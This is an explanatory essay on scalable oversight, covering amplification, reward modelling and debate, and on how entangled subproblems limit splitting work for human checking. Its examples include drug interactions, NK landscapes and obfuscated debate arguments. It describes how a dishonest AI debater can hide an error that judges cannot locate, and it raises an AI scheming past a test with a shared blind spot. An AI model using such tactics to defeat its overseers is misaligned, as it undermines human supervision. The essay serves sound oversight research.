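# Entangled knowledge and the limits of splitting tasks for human oversight

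## How oversight schemes split problems, and what makes knowledge entangled

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems doing work too large or too difficult for one person to check. Developers train these systems by having a person rate outputs, then making highly rated kinds of output more common. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists cases where an unaided person cannot: machine code is too technical, a corporate computer network is too complex, and a new gene in an ecosystem may take years to show its effects.

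Several proposals try to get around this by decomposition, which means splitting a problem into subproblems and combining their answers into an answer to the whole. Each piece goes to someone who can handle it, and nobody has to understand everything. The hope behind them has a name, the factored cognition hypothesis: people can break hard thinking into small tasks, each solvable without knowledge of the wider problem. Taken strictly, this is a bold idea. Someone who works on one piece of a physics problem would not need to know that the problem is about physics. (The research organisation Ought later tried this out on human volunteers.)

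Splitting a problem helps when the pieces are separable, meaning that a person can judge each one correctly without the others and a known rule combines those judgements into a judgement of the whole. Pieces are entangled if the correctness of one, its effect, or its likely errors depend on the others. Judging entangled pieces separately gives misleading results, even when each judge is careful.

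### Three ways to split a problem

Iterated amplification starts from a thought experiment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A person with a hard question can hand parts of it to copies of themselves, and each copy can do the same, forming a tree. Christiano called this tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, who studied oversight schemes at OpenAI, illustrated it with holiday planning in an interview with Daniel Filan. One copy looks up flight prices, another climates and a third travel restrictions, and the person at the top picks a destination from their reports. The argument for HCH is that if everyone in the tree is trying to give good answers, the tree's answers should be trustworthy.

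Nobody can build such a tree, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed approximating it through training. A human expert receives a question, asks the current model several subquestions one at a time, and then answers the original question. Training teaches the model to give the expert's final answer directly. The improved model then handles the next batch of subquestions, so the expert can answer slightly harder questions. The expert both judges the subanswers and combines them.

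Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A model trained this way learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split each puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program, rather than a human, did the splitting. The result is good evidence that a model can learn from a split that somebody already has, but no evidence that people can find such splits for real problems, as the paper acknowledges.

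Recursive reward modelling splits the evaluation of a piece of work. Leike and colleagues gave the example of an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helper AIs summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user combines these reports into an overall rating, which is used to train the writing AI. The user has trained the helpers in the same way, on narrower tasks that are easier to rate. Leike and colleagues said the list of aspects has to be exhaustive, because training can push any unrated aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggested having one AI propose the list and another look for what is missing. They left open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones in the AIs they help train.

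Debate splits problems differently and leaves the judge much less work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs argue for rival answers and a person decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. In recursive debate, one AI splits its argument into subclaims, which are smaller claims that support a larger one. The other AI disputes one subclaim, the first AI splits that one further, and so on until a person can judge the last. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) gave an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI writes a large code change, and the other objects that a particular function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one line that calls a library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that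 up in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

The combining rule here is close to logic, because a claim fails if any of its subclaims is false. The judge sees only one path through the argument and relies on the opponent to have chosen the weakest one. This does not work if the opponent cannot find the weakest path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol to handle obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can locate, but it requires stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only a little.

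### What the schemes take for granted

All three schemes assume that a judge can assess one piece without the rest, that somebody knows the rule for combining the judgements, and that errors in different pieces are not linked. An example from Irving and colleagues shows that splitting a problem works well when these assumptions hold. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is roughly a billion. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false. Bob names a false one, Alice splits that range in half, and after thirty rounds a single number remains. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

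That test doesn't depend on the other billion numbers, and the counts are combined by addition, so Bob can trace an error anywhere to its source.

Few practical questions look like this. Christiano and colleagues worked through a more realistic case, the comparison of two public transit designs. Their outline puts the forecast of passenger numbers in one branch and the estimate of delays in another. But passengers abandon an unreliable line, so whoever forecasts the numbers needs to know about the delays. Combining the branches also takes much more than addition, because somebody has to decide how much reliability is worth in money, and the scheme leaves that to the expert's judgement.

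A fair reply is that Christiano and colleagues do not need a perfect split. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, the team's answers are still worth learning from. This seems right about average quality, but it is less reassuring about errors that come from ignoring how the pieces interact, since a team can improve on average and still make those errors.

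The assumption about errors looks the weakest, because all three schemes can use copies of one model as workers. In amplification, copies of one model produce the subanswers. Leike and colleagues allow the helpers in reward modelling to be copies of the AI whose work they help to rate. Barnes told Filan that a debate would probably use two copies of the same model. Copies can work without seeing each other's answers and still make the same mistakes. If both debaters hold the same false belief, neither will dispute it.

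### Four kinds of entanglement

Pieces can depend on one another in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The simplest problem is missing context. A context-limited judge, meaning a person or model that sees only the piece it is judging, lacks a fact that would change the verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a case in which an argument uses the same word in different senses in two subclaims. Suppose "safe" means "passed every test" in one subclaim and "will not harm users" in the other. Each subclaim may be true in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow. A judge who sees only the subclaim at the end of a debate cannot notice this. The other side can address the problem by saving a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate and asking it what the word meant, before it knows where the argument went. The sketch notes that this kind of cross-examination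 avoids the problem, but that prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, does not.

Choices can also interact to cause harm, even when every judge has all the facts about their own piece and judges it correctly. A transit authority might drop two stations from a new rail line because buses serve the area, while its bus department cuts those routes because the rail line is coming. Either cut would be sensible without the other, but together they leave the area with neither service.

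Pieces can also share causes of error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of ten research papers by an AI, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals. If each paper has a one in ten chance of missing a scheming successor and the chances are independent, all ten miss it one time in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same test and the test has a blind spot, they all miss it one time in ten. Each paper looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only one cannot tell which case applies.

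The last kind is a judgement that requires one person to know several fields. It resembles missing context, but sending the missing fact does not help, because the recipient cannot tell what it implies. A structural engineer can read a chemist's report on a new coating and not realize that it matters to the welds. Some expertise is also hard to break into steps. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a model may rely on a rule of thumb that worked across all its training data, and a judge could check this only by going back through the data. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises the same worry about research taste, since a debater with good taste may have the right answer but no chain of subclaims to support it.

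### Doing the work and checking it

People split tasks either to do them or to check them, and a task may be easy to split for one purpose but not the other. Leike and colleagues mention the classic puzzle of finding a round trip on a map that visits every town exactly once. The search is hard to divide because a road chosen in one corner of the map limits the choices everywhere else, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every map. But people can easily divide the work of checking a proposed trip, with one person confirming that each road exists and another that the trip visits every town once.

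*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that cuts a very long task into tiny steps and assigns each step to language-model agents. It finished a million steps without a mistake. This is impressive evidence that work can be done in pieces when each step is simple enough to solve separately, but the paper leaves open which tasks cannot be split this way. The result also does not show that people could check an arbitrary project in the same pieces in which the agents carried it out.

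Iterated amplification falls awkwardly between the two purposes. It splits problems only to produce answers for training. The trained model may then solve a problem as a whole, while the person supervising still has only the pieces. Christiano and colleagues count whole-problem solving as an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering them together.

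### Three correct prescriptions

Medical specialists who divide a patient's treatment among themselves cannot always safely divide the checking in the same way. For example, a patient may take an ACE inhibitor, or a similar drug called an angiotensin receptor blocker, for high blood pressure. A heart specialist adds a diuretic, which makes the body shed fluid. Later, an orthopaedic clinic prescribes an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as naproxen for a bad knee. Each drug suits the condition its prescriber is treating.

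The trouble is in the kidney, which filters blood under pressure. The pressure depends on how much fluid is in the body and how wide the vessels into and out of the filter are. A diuretic reduces the fluid, and the painkiller narrows the incoming vessel. The kidney can make up for both by narrowing the outgoing vessel, but an ACE inhibitor blocks the hormone system that does this.

Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, looked for this effect in the records of 487,372 British patients on blood pressure drugs. Over an average of almost six years, 2,215 of them were hospitalized with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The study compared each of these patients with up to ten similar patients who had not been hospitalized with it. It found no overall increase in kidney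 injury when a painkiller was added to one of the other drugs. Adding a painkiller to both raised the rate by 31% overall (rate ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.53) and by 82% in the first thirty days. After ninety days there was no increase.

The pattern also held when Lapi and colleagues left out patients with a recent hospital stay. The comparison group in each row took the same blood pressure drugs but no painkiller, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

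| Drugs taken together | Rate ratio for acute kidney injury | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diuretic and painkiller | 1.08 | 0.81 to 1.44 |
| ACE inhibitor (or similar) and painkiller | 0.92 | 0.67 to 1.27 |
| All three | 1.33 | 1.09 to 1.61 |

Suppose a different checker reviews each prescription. All three approve, and they are right about what they saw. Suppose instead that a different checker reviews each pair. On these figures, the two pairs with a painkiller show no clear excess risk, and the third pair, an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic, is a common treatment for heart failure. These checkers would also approve, and only someone with the whole list would see a problem.

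The evidence for the claim about pairs is shaky. In *Safety of coprescribing NSAIDs with multiple antihypertensive agents*, an editorial published alongside the study, Nitsch and Tomlinson pointed out that the confidence intervals for the pairs are wide. The results are compatible with a 44% increase in the rate when a diuretic is combined with a painkiller. The records also missed painkillers that patients bought without a prescription.

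In a newer study from Japan, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026) compared 92,880 patients with themselves at different times. Kidney injury was no more frequent when patients took all three drugs than when they took only a diuretic and a painkiller (ratio 1.01, interval 0.86 to 1.19). If that is right, the danger comes mostly from that pair, and a checker of the pair would catch it. But as Kunitsu and colleagues discuss, doctors often start or increase diuretics when a patient is already getting worse, which may partly explain why diuretics alone were associated with a nearly tenfold rate of kidney injury. A background risk that large could easily hide a modest contribution from the ACE inhibitor.

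Other studies do not settle this because they make different comparisons. Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, found that adding a painkiller to the other two drugs was associated with about double the rate of kidney injury (2.08, interval 1.58 to 2.74). *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* cites a meta-analysis of over two million people with a similar figure for all three drugs compared with no such exposure. Neither comparison shows whether a diuretic and a painkiller alone would have done the same damage. The safer conclusion is that checking prescriptions one at a time misses the risk either way, while checking them in pairs may or may not catch it.

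A reviewer can split the same problem better by asking what the patient's drugs do to fluid volume, to the vessel into the kidney's filter, and to the vessel out of it, instead of asking about each prescription. Each question covers all the drugs, and the three answers together reveal the danger. An expert in iterated amplification could ask these questions, and an opponent in a debate could go straight to them. But both would need to know how the kidney maintains its pressure, which none of the three prescribers needed to know to choose the right drug for the condition they were treating.

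## Why interacting parts cannot always be solved separately

Hardly any real problem splits into fully independent parts, so the practical question is how much the parts can interact before solving them separately stops working. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the classic answer in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that complex systems usually consist of parts within parts. Cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and employees form departments and departments form firms. The links inside a part are usually much stronger than the links between parts, and Simon called such systems nearly decomposable.

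His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours the temperature is almost even within each room, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their average temperatures. One thermometer per room is enough to track these long-run changes.

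Someone checking a one-hour forecast for a single room can therefore ignore the rest of the building. For a one-week forecast, they need a number from every other room, but still nothing about the cubicles. The one-hour method would give a badly wrong one-week forecast because, in a building of twenty equal rooms, a room's own starting temperature has only a twentieth of the weight in determining its final temperature.

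Simon used a parable to explain why such systems are common. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts, and both must put down their work whenever a customer phones. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses little work when a customer calls. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of a call each time either of them adds a part, Tempus takes 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, since Tempus makes some 2.3 million placements per finished watch and Hora about 1,170.

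Hora's method depends on a finished subassembly staying good whatever happens to the rest of the watch. Simon's other example applies the same principle to search. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar trying combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The click shows that one dial is correct however the others are set, and a context-limited judge would need a similarly independent check on each piece of a larger problem.

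### Two parts that have to match

Some problems have no clicks, or misleading ones. Take a design with two parts, each of which comes in version A or version B, and suppose it earns the following amounts:

| | Second part A | Second part B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First part A | 2 | 0 |
| First part B | 0 | 3 |

The current design uses A for both parts and earns 2. A different checker reviews each part. The first checker considers switching the first part to B while the second stays at A, and rejects the change because earnings would fall to 0. The second checker rejects B for the second part for the same reason. Both are right about the change they considered, but the design stays at 2 when it could earn 3 with B in both parts. Checking each part more carefully would not help, because somebody has to consider changing both parts together.

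If the parts start mismatched, with the first as A and the second as B, the first checker recommends switching to B and the second recommends switching to A. If both act at once, the parts are mismatched again, and the checkers can go on swapping forever. Taking turns would end this, but whether the design earns 2 or 3 would then depend on which checker goes first.

A checker who inspects one piece of finished work may learn nothing about whether the whole works. Suppose one factory makes bolts and another drills the holes for them. Each factory is equally likely to use metric sizes or inches, they choose independently, and the product works only if they choose the same system. Before any inspection, the product has a one in two chance of working. If an inspector finds that the bolts are metric and perfectly made, the chance is still one in two. The same is true if an inspector checks only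 the holes.

The problem can get worse as the number of parts grows. Suppose each of twenty parts is independently and equally likely to be A or B, and the result is correct only if the number of Bs is even. A checker who has seen nineteen of the parts can still do no better than guess whether the result is correct.

The bolt problem is easy to fix once somebody knows about it. The two inspectors can each report a size to a third person. The factories can also agree on an interface, which is a stated set of facts about a piece that the other pieces may rely on, such as a drawing that gives the thread size. Even rough knowledge of the other part helps. If nine in ten drillers use metric, metric bolts will probably match. The problem is dangerous when nobody knows that the sizes have to match.

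### How the number of traps grows

Biologists study the same trap in evolution, where two mutations may each be harmful alone but helpful together. They describe the possible gene combinations as a landscape, in which a peak is a combination that no single mutation improves. A landscape can have several peaks only if it contains pairs of mutations that reverse each other's effects, as the switches to B do in the table above (Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues, 2026, *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*). Such a pair does not guarantee a second peak (*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, 2026), because a third mutation may provide another route to the better combination.

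The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed with colleagues in the 1980s, lets researchers set how much the parts of a design interact. A design has N parts, each in one of two versions. Each part contributes a score that depends on its own version and the versions of K other parts, and the computer draws a random score for every combination. The design's total score is the sum of these contributions. A design is a local optimum if no change to a single part improves the total. Such a design would pass inspection by N checkers who each ask only whether changing their own part would improve the whole.

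If K is zero, the parts do not interact and the only local optimum is the best design, so the checkers can be trusted. At the other extreme, K is N − 1 and changing any part redraws every part's contribution, so the scores of neighbouring designs are unrelated. Each design has N neighbours and outscores all of them with probability 1/(N + 1), so the 2ᴺ designs include 2ᴺ/(N + 1) local optima on average. That is about 93 of 1,024 designs with ten parts, and about 50,000 of a million with twenty. Between these extremes, the number rises with K, as Buzas and Dinitz (2014) note in *An analysis of NK landscapes*.

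So with ten fully interacting parts, the checkers would pass about 93 designs, of which only one is the best. The others may not be good. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) cites a large evolution experiment that found 514 peaks, of which only 74 had high fitness. This is only one experiment, and in other systems a larger share of the peaks may have high fitness.

A problem with many local optima can still be easy to split, because the difficulty depends at least as much on which parts interact as on how many do. Suppose a design has twelve parts in four groups of three, and each part affects only the other two in its group. By the formula above, there are on average two local optima per group and sixteen for the whole design. Checkers who each handle a single part could get stuck at any of them. But if one checker per group compares all eight versions of that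 group, the four checkers are certain to find the best of the 4,096 possible designs after examining 32 group versions. Ghafari and colleagues found that clustering a fixed amount of interaction into blocks like these slightly increases the number of local optima, while concentrating it in a few parts greatly reduces the number.

### Splitting too finely or not finely enough

The groups in that example were given, but *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulates firms that have to guess them. Each firm makes thirty yes-or-no decisions, which form five groups of six, with strong links inside the groups and a few weak links between them. The firm divides the decisions equally among some number of modules, which are parts of a system designed to be built and changed with little knowledge of the other parts. In every period, each module's team picks one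 of its decisions at random and reverses it if that would raise the module's own score. All the teams act at once, and nobody checks the effect on the firm.

A random set of decisions scores about 0.5. After 100 periods, firms with the correct five modules averaged 0.680 and firms with a single module 0.663. Firms with thirty modules, one per decision, cycled between 0.565 and 0.575 and made almost no progress after the tenth period. Each team's improvement changed what was best for the others, as with the two checkers who keep swapping A and B.

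Firms with three or six modules did about as well as firms with five, so small mistakes in the number of modules did little harm. The single-module firms were slow because they tried only one change per period, but by period 1,000 they had reached 0.685, slightly above where the five-module firms levelled off. Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that a designer who is unsure should lean towards too few modules.

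This advice needs some qualification. When firms could only copy modules from one another and not make their own changes, splitting too finely did less harm than splitting too coarsely. When firms could do both, splitting too finely again did more harm, but the penalties per module were not very different, at 0.0075 for each module too many and 0.0059 for each one too few. Much of the damage at the extreme arises because a firm can have 25 modules too many but only four too few.

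A bigger obstacle to using the advice in AI oversight is that human supervisors split problems because they cannot see how each change affects the whole. A single-module firm in the simulation can see exactly how any change affects all thirty decisions. For human supervisors, larger pieces reduce missed interactions only until the pieces become too large to judge.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also quote an account of how Intel designed its Itanium chip. As many as 500 people worked on it, with separate groups designing modules before anyone knew quite how they would fit together. When engineers first combined the modules, in 1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically. Engineers later made small design changes to speed up slow signals, and many of these changes forced other groups to redo their modules.

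### How a wrong split locks in a poor solution

Splitting a problem into the right number of pieces is not enough if the wrong parts are grouped together. Marengo and Dosi (2005), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, give an example with three parts, each set to 0 or 1. From best to worst, the eight designs are 100, 010, 110, 011, 001, 000, 111 and 101.

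A person who changes one part at a time and starts at 010 is stuck, because all three neighbouring designs are worse. Starting from 011 or 001 leads to the same dead end. But if the person can change the first two parts together, they can go straight from 010 to 100, and they will eventually reach 100 from any start. If they can instead change only the first and third parts together, or only the second and third, 010 remains a dead end. All three arrangements consist of a pair and a single part, so the person cannot tell from their sizes which one is right.

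A bad split can also look good for a long time, so a short trial can lead people to choose it. Marengo and Dosi ran two searches on a twelve-part problem that had no correct split. The search that changed one part at a time improved quickly and was ahead throughout the first 180 rounds, but then it got stuck. The search that could change all twelve parts together improved slowly and reached the best design only after more than 3,000 rounds.

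In Marengo and Dosi's results on the NK model, a little interaction spread across every part was enough to make the problem practically indivisible. With twelve parts and even a very small K, the finest split that guaranteed the best design usually kept all or nearly all the parts in one block. This is compatible with Simon's argument because his rooms are linked weakly, while a small K limits only the number of links. Changing one neighbour still redraws a part's whole contribution. Marengo and Dosi also required the split to reach the best design from every starting point. When they accepted any design in the top few per cent, much finer splits worked. An imperfect split is therefore fine for many practical purposes, as long as "good enough" is really the standard.

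### The cost of finding a good split

Marengo and Dosi describe a procedure that finds the finest correct split for any problem of this kind. It starts from a list of all possible designs, ranked from best to worst. For thirty parts, the list has over a billion entries, and the first entry is already the solution to the problem. They conclude that finding the best split is harder than solving the problem.

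Testing the parts for interactions directly is not much easier. To be sure that two of thirty parts never interact, a designer would have to compare them under every combination of settings of the other 28. That takes 268 million comparisons for each of the 435 pairs. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite work showing that the general problem of designing large interacting systems is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

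These results concern the worst case, or a designer who knows nothing about how the parts work. Engineers know without testing 268 million combinations that a car's seat covers do not affect its fuel pump. A good split can also be reused on many similar problems, so the work of finding it is shared among them. In amplification experiments by Christiano and colleagues, one hand-written program split every instance of a puzzle. The theory is more worrying for new problems, where the supervisor does not know how the parts work and has no earlier split to reuse.

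As with the three prescriptions, asking different questions about the same parts can produce a better split. In the payoff example, one checker could ask whether the two parts match and repair any mismatch. Another could ask which version a matching pair should use, compare the payoffs of 2 and 3, and choose B. Both questions are easy and neither checker blocks the improvement, but only someone who knew that the parts interact would think to ask them.

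### How much real problems interact

Simulations of this kind cannot establish how entangled real problems are, because the programmer chooses in advance how entangled the simulated problems will be, for example by setting K. Ethiraj and Levinthal built five nearly separate groups into their firms, while Marengo and Dosi mostly used random rankings, in which almost everything depends on everything else.

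Simon thought random systems were a poor guide to the world. He wrote that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems but common in nature. This may be because complex things form faster from stable parts, as in his parable of the watchmakers. He also admitted that the evidence might be biased, because people may largely fail to notice or understand any important systems that do not divide into parts within parts.

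His explanation also covers only things that grew or that people built from stable parts. An AI that searches for whole plans and receives a reward only for the final result has no comparable reason to produce plans that divide neatly, so its plans may be more entangled than the human plans they replace. Researchers could measure whether they are, much as software researchers already count the links between files in real programs.

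## What debate theory proves about splitting an argument

In a debate, one of the AIs proposes how to split the problem, so the supervisor does not have to find a good split. Computer scientists have treated debate as a game with exact rules to study how hard a problem a judge can settle this way while understanding only small pieces of it.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved the founding result of debate theory, which is that a judge with limited time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE consists of the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. It includes many questions about whether a player can force a win in a board game. Answering one directly means considering every reply to every move. But if two perfect players play the game once, the judge only has to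 see who won.

Recursive debate applies the same idea to arguments. Suppose Alice splits each claim into ten subclaims, and does this for six levels. There are then a million claims at the bottom, and the judge looks at only one. That claim settles the question only if Bob picked a false subclaim at every level. The 2018 proof ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

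A real Bob has limited computing power. In the earlier prime-counting example, he could name the false half-count because a computer can count the primes below a billion in seconds. If the range ran to numbers with hundreds of digits, no computer could count the primes in it, and Bob might have to guess which half-count is false.

### An error that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem also arises when people debate. A dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument for an answer that both sides knew was wrong.

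Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Nobody has publicly factored it, but a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, because prime numbers pass certain tests that other numbers usually fail. For any odd prime p, for instance, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

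Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and RSA-2048 into a thousand intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test and knows she is wrong, but to identify a false claim he would have to find a factor, which neither of them can do. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so at most two of the thousand claims are false. If Bob picks one at random, he has at most a one in 500 chance of picking a false one. Alice then splits that interval too, and Bob has to guess correctly again.

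Each interval either contains a factor or does not, whatever the others contain, and the combining rule is simple. The entanglement is in the likely errors. Bob is certain that at least one of the thousand claims is false, but he has almost no evidence against any particular one, so judging each claim separately leaves out the most important thing he knows.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. Bob could perhaps persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof about a primality test, so his failure to name a bad interval means little. They worry more about ordinary questions, where the judge has no such clue. The judge sees a long argument, one debater who insists that there is an error somewhere and another who denies it. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, so the judge can rarely tell it from a sound one by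 checking individual steps.

### The debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano ran their debates on physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Their first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano replaced them with people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument carefully but did not already know the physics.

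As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could defend a wrong answer to every physics question they studied with an argument that looked honest. The honest arguments were also long, which made the problem worse. Two of them already had about thirty claims each when less than half of the argument had been spelled out. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom of an argument was between nearly 100% and 96%.

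Such small differences matter in a long argument. If thirty claims must all be true and each independently has a 96% chance, the argument has only a 29% chance of being right. At 99% each, it has a 74% chance. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

This is good evidence that the problem can arise in plain language, but it does not show how often. The researchers took part in the debates themselves, gave no success rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. Some honest arguments could also have been better. In one iceberg debate, the honest side would probably have lost on one claim because the debater had not thought hard enough about what evidence was available.

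Barnes and Christiano's explanation is that an expert's reasons for believing something may not match any argument a layperson can follow. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one way of setting up a new problem will work and another will get messy. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to replace this feeling with a much longer argument that avoids the usual shortcuts, and the physicist may be no better than anyone else at finding errors in that argument.

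A judge cannot simply reject arguments that differ from how the debater reached the conclusion, because that rule would also reject honest experts' arguments. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

### Answers that depend on one another

The same experiments exposed a problem with judging claims one at a time. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below some number X, and also that it has none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 50% chance of being true. A judge who treats the two probabilities as independent will multiply them and conclude that Alice has a 25% chance of being right, although Bob knows she is wrong.

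Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of dependent answers. They fixed it by having both debaters assume Alice's earlier answers when assessing her later ones. Bob now gives the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. Multiplying these gives the correct probability that both are true, which is zero. Bob can now express what he knows, but he is no closer to finding the false claim. The fix also makes the pieces less separate, because whoever judges the second claim must be told to assume the first.

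Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters earn points. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. They instead used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, Alice gains about 0.02 points over Bob when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so on average she does better by saying 98%.

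Barnes and Christiano made another repair to handle arguments whose claims are all true but whose overall implication is misleading. They let debaters dispute the step that combines the claims, by asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said. This question can be as hard as the original one, because someone has to consider the claims together to answer it.

### Writing out the whole argument

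One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up recursion. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form a person could judge. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 article about this work, uses the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice lists the studies, predicts whether an expert would see a clear flaw in each one, and does the statistics. Bob can repeat her work and find any step where she cheated. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the review itself takes, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The judge has to answer only a fixed number of questions, however long the review is.

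The difficulty is the length of the written argument. Suppose an AI solves a problem in a million steps, each of which would take another million steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a trillion steps. If Alice could write out the first million steps and then justify only the one Bob disputes, she would write only two million. But Bob would have to know which of the first million steps was wrong, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

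The article also explores a way for Bob to expose bluffing. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the result. Bob already knows the factors, so he can catch her if she pretends to know them. This works only if Bob can create realistic test questions together with their answers, and for some cryptographic puzzles that is as hard as solving the puzzle. The researchers acknowledged they did not know how to make the idea work in general.

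### Making Alice find Bob's mistake

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, changes who has to find an error. Alice, the prover, still splits the claims. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to say which one is false, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The computer draws an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
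2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The computer draws one combination using these probabilities, and an agreed rule turns it into an answer to the claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
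5. Alice chooses a subclaim and the process repeats. After d splits, a person judges the last claim, and their verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose a claim is true, but Bob gives it only a 30% chance. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim. If Bob is honest about the subclaims and his new probabilities imply that the claim is 80% likely, Alice gains 0.5 points on average, multiplied by the weight of that round. Bob can avoid this loss by understating the subclaims' probabilities too, but then Alice picks one of those subclaims and continues. Eventually he must either contradict himself or disagree with the human judge. Later rounds carry more weight, so Bob cannot profit by lying early and becoming honest later.

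Now suppose Alice is the dishonest one. She offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice must continue with one, which will probably be true, so Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, his probability will be off by about 0.01. Alice scores almost nothing because she cannot find a large mistake in Bob's probabilities.

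Bob has to consider combinations of subclaims because ten separate probabilities would not be enough. If the subclaims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true 35% of the time. Bob knows that all ten are never true together, and he can express this only by giving that combination zero probability.

### How much one mistake can change the conclusion

An honest Alice also needs protection from a Bob who makes many small mistakes. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is only slightly off but the conclusion changes completely, she has no large mistake to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her way of splitting the problem to be stable.

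The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how stable a split is. A split is ρ-stable if changing the correct answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every value of ε and any pattern of changes. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

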